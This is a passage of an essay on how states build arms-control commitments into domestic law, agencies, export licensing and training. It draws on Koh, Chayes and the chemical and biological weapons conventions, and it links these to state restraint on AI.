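# How International Commitments Are Built into National Law, Bureaucracy and Military Doctrine, and What This Means for AI Restraint

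## How an international commitment becomes a domestic rule

An international commitment is a promise that one state makes to others, such as to destroy a class of weapon or to refuse certain exports. The promise alone has little effect inside the country, because soldiers follow their manuals, customs officers follow their regulations, and judges in many countries will not apply a treaty until a parliament has turned it into a statute. Governments that mean to keep a promise, and some that do not, therefore give it effect at home through a law, an agency, an export-licensing routine or a military training programme. Each of these is a domestic anchor. The wider process by which an outside rule becomes part of a state's own law, procedures and professional habits is called internalization.

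Anchoring a commitment in domestic institutions matters because international law has no police force. A state that breaks an arms treaty may face sanctions, a protest note, or nothing. Outside enforcement is less necessary if the state's own officials follow the rule because it is their job, their legal duty, or their office's routine. AI restraint, meaning limits that states accept on developing or using certain AI systems, faces the same problem. A limit that rests only on a president's signature can end when that president leaves office.

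### Treaties that apply directly and treaties that need a statute

Lawyers sort legal systems into "monist" and "dualist" ones. In a purely monist system, according to the law professor Curtis Bradley, quoted in National Review, international law enters domestic law automatically. In a dualist system the two are separate, and a treaty has no effect in domestic courts until the legislature acts. The Netherlands is close to purely monist. Dutch judges can apply a sufficiently clear treaty provision and set aside a Dutch statute that conflicts with it. Britain, which is dualist, ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in the early 1950s, but Parliament did not write it into British law until 1998.

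The United States Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaties, which courts can apply as they stand, from treaties that need implementing legislation, a national statute that gives the treaty domestic effect. The United Nations convention on international sales contracts is self-executing. It entered into force for the United States in 1988 and, as Koh (2006) points out in *Why Transnational Law Matters*, overrides the ordinary American commercial code when buyer and seller do business in different member countries.

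Most of the major multilateral treaties that the United States has joined in recent decades have needed a statute to take effect in domestic law. One reason is that, on the usual view, only Congress can spend public money or create a federal crime, so a treaty that obliges its members to punish private offenders needs a statute whatever its text says. Another reason is that when the Senate consents to a human rights treaty, it normally declares that the treaty is not self-executing, so courts cannot enforce it until both houses have legislated. The process can take decades. American diplomats helped draft the Genocide Convention of 1948, but the United States did not complete ratification, with a statute to implement it, until November 1988.

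Without a statute, a head of government who wants to honour an international commitment may be unable to do so, as *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed the state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable domestic law without an act of Congress, and that the president could not make it so by himself. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the group, in August 2008.

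Applying a treaty directly is quicker than passing legislation, but it is not clearly more durable. American courts let a later statute override an earlier treaty, and presidents have in practice withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. After a withdrawal, a self-executing treaty stops being domestic law, whereas an implementing statute normally remains in force until the legislature repeals it.

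### Koh: interaction, interpretation, internalization

The best-known account of how states make outside rules their own comes from Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's legal adviser. His *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999) begins by distinguishing complying with a rule from obeying it. A driver who brakes from 100 miles an hour to 60 on seeing a police car complies with the speed limit, while one who keeps to it on an empty road because he has accepted the rule as his own obeys it. Koh thinks any legal system, domestic or international, depends mostly on obedience, and he asks how states come to obey.

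His answer is a cycle that he calls transnational legal process. Somebody (an activist group, a litigant, another government) brings an issue before a body that can state the law, such as a court or a treaty conference, and that body interprets the rule. The party that started the cycle then tries to get the other side to internalize the interpretation, which means treating it as a domestic obligation. His main American example began with *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala*, in which a federal appeals court in 1980 allowed Paraguayan victims to sue a Paraguayan official for torture under an eighteenth-century American statute. Other courts followed, and Congress drew on those rulings when it passed the Torture Victim Protection Act in the early 1990s. Work on the act helped persuade reluctant officials in the first Bush administration to accept ratification of the UN Convention against Torture.

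A country can internalize a rule legally, through executive orders, legislation or court rulings, or politically, when its leaders accept the rule and argue for it as government policy. Koh adds a social route, in which the public comes to take the rule for granted. He notes that the order varies, and gives the example that Americans had accepted the norm against genocide long before the Senate did.

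Koh's lecture treats the bureaucratic route separately, and this route matters most for arms and technology. Ministries employ lawyers to check policy against international obligations. Offices write standard operating procedures, much as companies do for workplace safety or sexual harassment, and later decisions build on those procedures. Koh compares the resulting habits to riverbeds that channel conduct toward compliance. Deviating is still possible, but it causes friction with other offices and other treaties.

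In 1988 a presidential proclamation extended American territorial waters from three miles to twelve, and the US Coast Guard wrote the new limit into its procedures. In 1992 the government was returning Haitian refugees it stopped on the high seas, but bringing those who reached territorial waters ashore for legal proceedings. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and began planning to send the passengers back. Then someone pointed a Justice Department official to a 1988 legal opinion on the new limit. The Coast Guard consulted the Justice and State Departments and brought the boat in.

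Koh's story shows only that routine can correct a mistake, since, as he tells it, nobody at the top had decided that this particular boat should go back. Under the same policy, habit and statute together failed to stop a president who had decided to return Haitians intercepted on the high seas. The United States had ratified the refugee convention, and Congress had written a ban on returning refugees to their persecutors into immigration law. Koh and his students sued to enforce the ban, but the Supreme Court held that it did not apply outside American territory. Policy toward the Haitians changed in 1994, after political pressure from Black members of Congress and others.

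### Chayes: the treaty changes the bureaucracy

In *An Inquiry into the Workings of Arms Control Agreements*, a 1972 article in the Harvard Law Review, Abram Chayes, who had been the State Department's legal adviser under President Kennedy, argued that arms control treaties change how governments work internally. A government is a large set of offices, not a single person who can reconsider the treaty afresh each day. By the time the treaty enters into force, many of those offices have approved it, some officials have staked their careers on it, and planners have drawn up programmes and budgets that assume it. A leader who wants to break the treaty has to undo much of this, and will have trouble doing so quietly.

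*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) lists the bodies that normally help prepare an American arms control position: the national security staff, the State and Defense Departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA, and sometimes the Energy Department or NASA. Even more bodies had to clear the agreement on the ozone layer. Each office bargains for its own concerns before the diplomats propose anything, so the final text already contains compromises the bureaucracy can accept.

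Careers tie officials to a treaty because those who negotiate it often end up running it. For most of the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, many of the people at its meetings had drafted it, and a breach of their own rules embarrassed them personally. This loyalty presumably fades as the drafters retire. A military that has planned around a limit also has its own reasons to want the limit kept. During the Cold War, Pentagon witnesses repeatedly told Congress that arms treaties with the Soviet Union gave them the predictability they needed.

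Chayes and Chayes argue that compliance becomes the default once the treaty is in force, because analysis takes time and effort and officials save it for urgent matters. Opponents of the treaty inside the government usually argue about what its words mean rather than propose breaking it, and anyone who does want an open violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Chayes and Chayes, with others, developed this argument into what critics named the managerial school. Its members attribute most breaches to vague texts, weak administrative capacity or changed circumstances. They recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about who is doing what, with only a small role for punishment.

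The evidence for all this is weaker than its reputation suggests. Koh relies on the lawyer Louis Henkin's famous line that almost all nations observe almost all of international law almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes quote the same line and remark that, as far as they know, nobody has ever supplied evidence for it. They treat the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption, which they say nobody can verify. They also describe a case that counts against their view. American officials spent more than a decade negotiating the Law of the Sea convention, with all the internal vetting that implies, but a new administration then rejected the treaty, which the United States had not yet joined.

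### Four anchors, and who can undo them

Koh and Chayes describe processes. The things those processes leave behind are easier to inspect, and four of them recur in arms control.

| Anchor | What it does | Who must act to undo it | How it can fail without repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Makes a breach unlawful at home, often a crime | The legislature | Prosecutors bring no cases, or a court reads the text narrowly |
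| Agency | Gives named officials the job of carrying out the commitment | The legislature, if a statute created the agency; otherwise the head of government or a minister | Ministers leave posts empty or cut the budget |
| Export licensing | Blocks a sale until an official approves it | The legislature for the underlying law; usually a minister for the lists and criteria | A minister approves the one sale that matters |
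| Military training | Teaches soldiers and commanders the rule as part of their trade | The defence minister or senior commanders, who can rewrite manuals and directives | Instructors drop the course and trained officers retire |

Most of the problems are in the last column. A government hollows out a law or agency by leaving it in place but removing its staff, money or tasks, which rarely requires a vote. Formal abolition is harder. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency by statute in 1961 and needed another statute to fold it into the State Department in 1999. Some treaties require an office of this kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges each member to name or create a national authority to carry it out.

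Export licensing requires a written decision on every sale, so a named official has to consider the commitment each time. But each decision is also a chance to make an exception, and a government can abandon the policy one licence at a time without changing the licensing law.

Of the four, training is the easiest to cancel, but its effects are perhaps the slowest to disappear. A department head can cancel a course overnight by directive, an internal order that can be changed without the legislature, but a colonel will still have the habits learned as a lieutenant. How far such habits hold against contrary orders is an empirical question that neither Koh nor the Chayeses settle.

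### Shallow treaties, unexplained habits and empty promises

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the most damaging criticism of the managerial school in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argue that states keep their treaties largely because they sign treaties that require little of them. They compare the managerialists to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, finds no increase in wrong notes at concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras had switched to easier music.

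A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each is tempted to cheat on a deal to lower them. A 5 percent cut holds if each side can threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

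Downs and colleagues' reading of Cold War arms control fits the model fairly well. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides had or were already building. The treaty from the second round required cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Such promises were easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and navies cheated on it. Downs and colleagues cite the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, at close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser 20 percent over its announced size. The US Navy justified its extra tonnage with a clause about protecting ships against air and submarine attack, which is the kind of argument over wording that the Chayeses expect. These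 cases are still awkward for the 1972 thesis, because the ships went ahead even though a warship takes years to build and needs approval from many people.

One reply is that the agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s were deeper. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede this but doubt it matters much, since the Soviet system that had driven the arms race was collapsing anyway. A more useful reply draws on their own argument, which treats domestic law as one form of enforcement. Their example is the European Community, where integration deepened alongside the establishment of European law in members' legal systems. If deep agreements need enforcement, and national courts can supply some of it, then domestic anchors matter more for a demanding treaty than for an easy one.

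Another complaint is that the theory's mechanism is unclear. When President Obama nominated Koh as legal adviser in 2009, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, objected that in Koh's theory officials become habituated to international law "by a process that Koh does not explain". A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Trump vs. International Law* (2018) found the theory hard to grasp because it was used to explain so much. These criticisms are partly unfair, because legal advisers with a mandate, written procedures and the difficulty of reopening settled questions together form a mechanism. Shaffer's *Transnational Legal Process and State Change* (2010) also argues that norms spread only through people, often in networks of officials, and that the effects differ from state to state. But nobody in this group offers a way to tell in advance how strong a habit is or what will break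 it.

Habits can also preserve a wrong interpretation of a treaty. In *The Assumptions of Koh's Transnational Legal Process as Counter-Strategy*, Martin asks what follows if the interpretations a government internalizes were invalid to begin with. Officials learn their lawyers' reading of a treaty and will defend it just as loyally if it is self-serving.

Some commitments never reach practice. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, compares ratification of human rights treaties with records of state repression from 1976 to 1999. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that governments often ratified treaties as window dressing, and that practice sometimes got worse afterwards. Sociologists call this gap between formally adopting a rule and following it decoupling. The finding is a strong reason not to rely on counts of signatures or statutes. It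 bears less directly on anchors, because ratification records do not show whether a state also created an office, paid its staff and gave them something to do. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that the international human rights movement did improve practice, through pressure from civil society groups, so their findings are closer to Koh's account than the headline result suggests.

### Does the commitment survive when leaders no longer want it?

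These objections make most of the usual evidence hard to use. When a state keeps a promise its leaders still like, this is not evidence that anchors work, since the leaders would have behaved the same way without them. The useful cases are those where a government turned against a commitment that an earlier government had built into the state. For each case, we need to know whether the commitment survived in practice, and if it did, who kept it alive and by what power. Surviving in practice means that the weapons stayed unbuilt or the licences stayed refused, so a commitment that everybody ignores has failed even if the law remains on the books.

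Passing the test is not necessarily good. Voters elect leaders partly to change policy, and the post on The Volokh Conspiracy objects to Koh's theory largely because Koh welcomes international law taking effect against the wishes of elected officials.

Koh applied something like this test to the first Trump administration. His 2018 book, as quoted by Hakimi, describes internalized norms as "routinized and 'sticky'", and hard to leave without sustained effort. Replying to critics in Opinio Juris' *International Law vs. Donald Trump* (2018), he credits an "outside strategy" of lawsuits and an "inside strategy" of officials who held to established rules under intense political pressure. Goldsmith's *Review of Harold Hongju Koh, The Trump Administration and International Law* (2019) concludes that Koh overstates how far any of this checked the president. A determined government can also sustain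 the effort needed to leave, and Observer Research Foundation's *Trump 2.0* (2026) describes the second Trump administration as speeding up an American withdrawal from international law.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, survived an attempt to reinterpret it but ended after the United States withdrew. The Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to make room for its missile defence programme. Senators and lawyers fought the new reading, and the Clinton administration dropped it. According to the post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Koh used the episode as an example of transnational legal process. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty's withdrawal clause required, and the United States left in June 2002. This removed the rule whose meaning officials had defended.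 No statute prevented the withdrawal, and one that Congress passed in 1999 had called for a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

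## Chemical and biological weapons bans: national laws and agencies

The missile defence treaty was easy to leave partly because so little American law depended on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is built more deeply into domestic law and bureaucracy. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they accept detailed duties concerning their own laws and agencies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs inspections. The older Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires fewer domestic measures and has no inspectors. Governments have broken both treaties, so we can examine what national laws and agencies did in each case and where they didn't help.

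### What Article VII requires

The OPCW's *Article VII* sets out most of the treaty's domestic duties. A member must prohibit everyone on its territory, including companies, from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and it must make violations a crime. It may not permit such activity in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, so that a chemist who makes sarin in another country can be tried at home.

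Each member must also have a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and with other members. The government must tell the OPCW which office this is when the convention enters into force for its country, and must report the laws and administrative measures it has adopted to implement the convention. Members must also help each other with legal cases and protect confidential data.

VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges members to make sure that people produce, trade and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. VERTIC is a London organisation that helps governments draft laws to implement the treaty. This duty needs the most staff because somebody has to collect production figures from factories every year, whereas a criminal ban can remain in law for decades without anyone acting on it.

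The convention leaves each country to implement it through its own "constitutional processes". In 2013 the members agreed on seven "initial measures" as the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons or declarable chemical plants. These cover definitions, controls on toxic chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a power to issue regulations, and the national authority. Countries with a chemical industry need more, such as rules that let foreign inspectors into private plants.

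### From an act of Congress to the factory gate

The US Senate consented to ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, days before the convention took effect. The treaty is not self-executing, as the US Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) later noted, so it needed a statute. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. Section 229 makes it a federal crime to possess or use a chemical weapon. Other parts of the act let the government demand records from companies and bring OPCW inspectors onto private property. If an owner refuses, officials have to ask a judge for a warrant.

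President Clinton named the State Department as the national authority in 1999. The Commerce Department, which already licensed exports of sensitive goods, became responsible for overseeing the chemical industry's compliance and published its rules at the end of that year.

Under those rules, a company compares its output with thresholds that depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry needs it. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds substances with almost no civilian use, such as sarin, and a laboratory has to declare production above 100 grams a year. Schedule 2 includes weapon ingredients that also have modest commercial uses, and the threshold is usually one tonne. Schedule 3 covers bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which factories use to make plastics, and the threshold is 30 tonnes. The company sends its declaration to the Commerce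 Department, which checks it before the government submits the national figures to the OPCW.

The OPCW then selects plants to visit. It gives at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 plant. Commerce Department staff meet the inspectors and stay with them throughout the visit, partly to protect the company's trade secrets.

All this took three years to set up. The United States submitted its industry declarations only in 2000, when inspectors had been visiting chemical firms in other countries for some time. Congress also added two exceptions that are not in the treaty. The president may refuse an inspection that he thinks could threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. The statute that implements the treaty therefore allows a president to violate it without breaking American law.

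### *Bond v. United States*

Section 229 reached the Supreme Court through the prosecution of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After discovering that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered potassium dichromate on Amazon. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times in 2006 and 2007 to spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend could see the powder and avoided it every time but once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. The local police took no action, but postal inspectors installed cameras, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon.

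The prosecutors had a case under the wording of the statute. The act follows the treaty's definition, under which any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacity or permanent harm is a weapon unless it is intended for a peaceful or other permitted purpose, and revenge is not such a purpose. The Court still overturned the conviction, by a vote of nine to none (SCOTUSblog, *Bond v. United States*). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that ordinary assaults are a matter for the individual American states, and that the Court would not read a federal law as covering them unless Congress had clearly said so. He doubted that governments negotiating about war crimes and terrorism were interested in conduct like Bond's. He added that even if they were, Article VII leaves a member country free to punish local crimes through local law.

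After the ruling, prosecutors can still use section 229 against terrorists, assassins and anyone whose act could cause mass suffering, but no longer in every case that the treaty's definition literally covers. Pennsylvania has its own law against assault, so the decision does not seem to have weakened the ban on chemical weapons in any way that matters to other countries.

Bond also made a more dangerous argument, that Congress has no power to punish a local assault merely because a treaty exists. The Justice Department relied on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision that a statute carrying out a valid treaty is also valid. The New York Times reported that Roberts avoided the issue by interpreting the law narrowly. Three justices would have held the statute unconstitutional as applied to Bond. If a later majority agrees with them, a number of implementing statutes will lose one of their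 legal foundations, though Congress's power over commerce would probably still support the rules for chemical companies.

### Twenty-eight years of legislating

Most members have been slower than the United States to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in national law. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) covers their progress up to the end of July 2025, when the convention had 193 members and had been in force for 28 years.

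| National legislation | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Covers some | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| None reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |

The number of countries with full legislation has grown by just under two a year since 2013. At that pace, the other 63 would need about three more decades. All 23 East European members have full laws, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. Wealth does not fully explain which countries have full laws, since Iceland, a wealthy country, still has only a partial one.

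Members have found it much easier to name an office than to pass a statute. Every member except Somalia has a national authority, but only 153 report that they fully prohibit what the convention prohibits, and these criminal bans are the most common legal measure. Only 132 report that their criminal law fully covers nationals abroad. In the roughly twenty countries that report a full ban but not full coverage abroad, a citizen could perhaps work on a chemical weapon overseas without committing a crime under that country's law.

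The OPCW gives mostly mundane reasons for the delays. Governments have other priorities, elections bring in politicians who need the convention explained from the beginning, officials leave without handing over what they know, and a few countries have nobody with the technical knowledge to draft the law. Of the 27 members without legislation, 25 have reported a draft to the OPCW, but some drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and are starting again.

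Chayes and Chayes would expect roughly this kind of shortfall, caused by weak administration rather than bad faith. Even easy promises can take governments a long time to carry out. Most of these countries never had chemical weapons and gave up nothing by joining, but they still needed decades to write the ban into law.

The governments themselves supply these numbers. Only nine of the 27 members without a law answered the OPCW's 2025 request for information, and the OPCW generally left the earlier entries unchanged for those that did not reply. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The totals also do not show whether anyone has ever used these laws.

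Even a complete law can go out of date. In November 2019 the members agreed to add new nerve agents to Schedule 1, including the Soviet-developed Novichok family. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later the OPCW could confirm that it was part of domestic law in 82 countries. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Countries that copied the schedules into their statutes need to amend them, while a law that refers to the convention's own list can pick up changes without a vote.

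### Who wants the system to continue

Once the institutions that implement the treaty exist, several groups have their own reasons to maintain them. Some officials in the national authorities have jobs that exist only because of the treaty. The OPCW relies on them to prepare the bill, consult the ministries and get the draft onto the legislature's agenda. Inspectors need a steady programme of visits, which some governments support. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for restoring the number of industry inspections to 241.

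Chemical companies probably have the strongest interest in the convention, because it restricts trade with countries outside it. Members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, and they need assurances about the final use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals. When the Senate debated ratification, the American industry's main association warned that staying out could cost its companies about $600 million a year in exports. For a large exporter, keeping its customers in Germany and Japan was worth a few days of plant inspections. A firm that already files declarations also has a reason to want its foreign competitors to file them.

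Destroying the old weapons created more jobs and budgets. In 1985, before any treaty required it, Congress ordered the Army to destroy most of its stockpile. People who lived near the depots fought for years over how to do this safely, and the United States missed the convention's final deadline of 2012. The work continued under every president until July 2023, when the Army finished, according to PolicyRisk's *Chemical and Biological Weapons*. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* records that every chemical weapons stockpile declared by a member of the convention had then been destroyed. No president had tried to stop the work, so its completion is weak evidence about what would have happened if one had.

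None of these groups has been able to protect the OPCW's income. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues for the year. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the destruction of banned munitions in Syria may stop. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) notes that the United States had paid late before. The 1998 act is still law, and American companies still have to file their declarations. But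 the act binds only individuals and firms, and it gives nobody in the United States the means to make the government pay its OPCW dues.

### Two biological weapons programmes

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. His government had concluded that biological weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the promise required little sacrifice, like those Downs and colleagues describe. The Army destroyed its stocks, and part of Fort Detrick, the Maryland base that had housed the laboratories, became a cancer research centre. Congress made biological weapons a crime in 1990, in the statute that carries out the Biological Weapons Convention.

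Despite Nixon's order, a CIA officer kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a Washington laboratory. CIA staff came across it in 1975, and a Senate committee under Frank Church questioned officials about it in public. No criminal statute or international inspector played any part in the discovery, but Congress could summon the CIA director to testify and newspapers would print his answers.

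The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official papers of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was expanding its own biological weapons programme when it joined the treaty in 1975. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that the government created in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. It employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

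The convention gave outsiders few ways to check or enforce compliance. Under its provision on national measures, reproduced in the University of Oregon's treaty database, each member must take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons within its territory. No article requires a member to name an office or admit inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the 1990s negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspections and a fuller article on national laws, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

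Biopreparat is also a problem for Abram Chayes's argument that bureaucracy holds a government to its treaties, because Biopreparat's offices, careers and budgets all depended on violating one. Its managers had plants to run and plans to fulfil. Many of the Soviet diplomats who defended their country's record abroad knew little or nothing about the work, and staff misled the British and American experts who visited some of the sites in 1991. Bureaucratic inertia protects whatever an office is already doing, so it helps a commitment only if officials have started to carry it out.

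### A complete law and a nerve agent

Secrecy and a weak treaty largely explain the Soviet case. They explain Russia's use of chemical weapons less well, because Russia has the law, the national authority and long experience with inspections. The OPCW counts Russia among the members whose legislation covers all initial measures, and the Russian criminal code punishes producing or using banned weapons. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes.

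Less than six months later, somebody put a Novichok agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain and lived in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle that contained the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the operation. In August 2020 another Novichok agent almost killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. According to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a collection of articles by the Washington think tank FDD, five European countries accused Russia in February 2026 of murdering him with a chemical weapon. Russia denies responsibility for all these attacks.

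Russian prosecutors already had the law they needed to act on the 2020 poisoning of Alexei Navalny, but the authorities refused to open a criminal investigation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had failed in its duty to investigate. The prosecutors and the security service suspected of the attack answer to the same president. American prosecutors, by contrast, pursued a chemical weapons charge over a minor thumb burn for seven years and lost in the Supreme Court, which the government did not control.

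Russia briefly had some of the public scrutiny it later lacked. In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the secret nerve agent programme, co-wrote an article in *Moscow News* revealing that the work was continuing. The state arrested him and put him on trial for disclosing secrets, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1994 after protests from scientists and journalists in Russia and abroad. By 2020 this kind of exposure had to come largely from outside official Russia. Reporters from Bellingcat and The Insider used phone and travel records to identify members of a security service team that had been following Navalny. Russia later banned both outlets as "undesirable" organisations.

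More inspection might have helped less than expected. OPCW inspectors normally visit the sites that a government declares, and Russia has never declared any Novichok work. The convention also allows a member to demand a "challenge" inspection anywhere on another member's territory at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Even a challenge inspection would have had difficulty finding the nerve agent, because a murder takes only a tiny quantity, which a small laboratory can make and hide. Regular inspectors with real powers would have had a far better chance of finding Biopreparat, which needed huge fermenters and thousands of staff. For violations on the scale of an assassination, independent prosecutors, courts and reporters probably matter more than inspectors.

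Syria had no implementing law, and the OPCW still listed it in that category in 2025. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but, as Koblentz recounts, President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. Russia had a full law and Syria had none, so a country's place in the OPCW's table is a poor guide to what its government will do. One reason is that the checklist mainly concerns controlling private persons. The OPCW's guide to good practice (2019) leaves out, for simplicity, the obligations of states that possess chemical weapons. That makes sense for the great majority of members, who need a way to stop a terrorist or a careless exporter. But the statute is a weak check on a president who orders a poisoning, because he appoints the people who would have to enforce it against him.

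### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council extended the duty to legislate to every state in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. Its Resolution 1540 requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit "non-State actors", such as terrorist groups, from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports.

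The resolution also binds countries that never joined the treaties. Israel, for example, has signed the Chemical Weapons Convention without ratifying it, and has not joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The resolution probably made the biggest difference for biological weapons, because the biological convention was vague about what national laws should contain and had no organisation to ask governments about them. A Security Council committee, helped by a small group of experts, now does this, and more than 180 states have sent it at least one report.

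Some governments objected that fifteen states were in effect legislating for the whole world. Most complied with the reporting duty anyway, perhaps because writing a report takes little effort. The committee cannot carry out inspections, and the resolution sets no automatic penalty for a state that has no law. It also defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority, so it largely doesn't cover a government's own weapons programme. A state could run a programme like Biopreparat and still submit every report the committee requires.

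### The On-Site Inspection Agency

Carrying out a treaty can also create an agency that outlasts it. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty allowed each side to inspect the other's bases on a scale neither had accepted before. A month later the Reagan administration set up the On-Site Inspection Agency within the Defense Department. The agency had to find Russian speakers and missile specialists quickly, send them to Soviet bases, and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. It also kept a permanent team outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah.

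Other agreements soon required people with the same skills, and by the mid-1990s the agency was also working on limits on nuclear tests, the treaty that capped conventional forces in Europe and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. For the chemical weapons ban, it escorted inspectors at American military sites, while the Commerce Department handled private industry. The armed services had their own reason to value this work, because trained escorts kept foreign inspectors away from secrets the treaties did not entitle them to see. In 1998 the Pentagon merged the agency into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over its inspectors and their tasks.

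Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States withdrew from it in August 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency continued because it also worked on other treaties. This work had kept the inspectors employed and their skills in use, so the United States did not have to start again with each new agreement. It also meant that by 2019 probably few careers in the agency depended on the missile treaty, although the Reagan administration had created the agency's predecessor for that treaty.

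## Export licensing: nuclear trade with India and the Dutch F-35 case

The On-Site Inspection Agency needed new treaties to keep its staff busy. An export-licensing office has steadier work, because companies apply to sell controlled goods every week, even when there are no new treaties. Its officials check each proposed shipment against the government's international commitments.

Some international promises take effect only through export licensing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is made up of governments that export nuclear technology. They began meeting after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The members adopt guidelines by consensus, but these are not a treaty. The group has no inspectors or court, so a guideline stops a sale only if officials in the exporting country refuse the licence.

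### One application, step by step

Suppose a British company wants to sell pressure sensors to a factory abroad. Chipmakers and uranium enrichment plants both use these sensors. The company has to check whether its product is on the control list, the government's catalogue of goods that need a licence. Exporters call this step "classification". Britain copied its entry for pressure sensors from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The entry covers sensors above a certain accuracy whose sensing parts contain materials such as nickel alloy, which resist the corrosive uranium gas in an enrichment plant. A sensor outside the entry may still need a licence if the company knows, or has been warned by officials, that the buyer is working on nuclear weapons.

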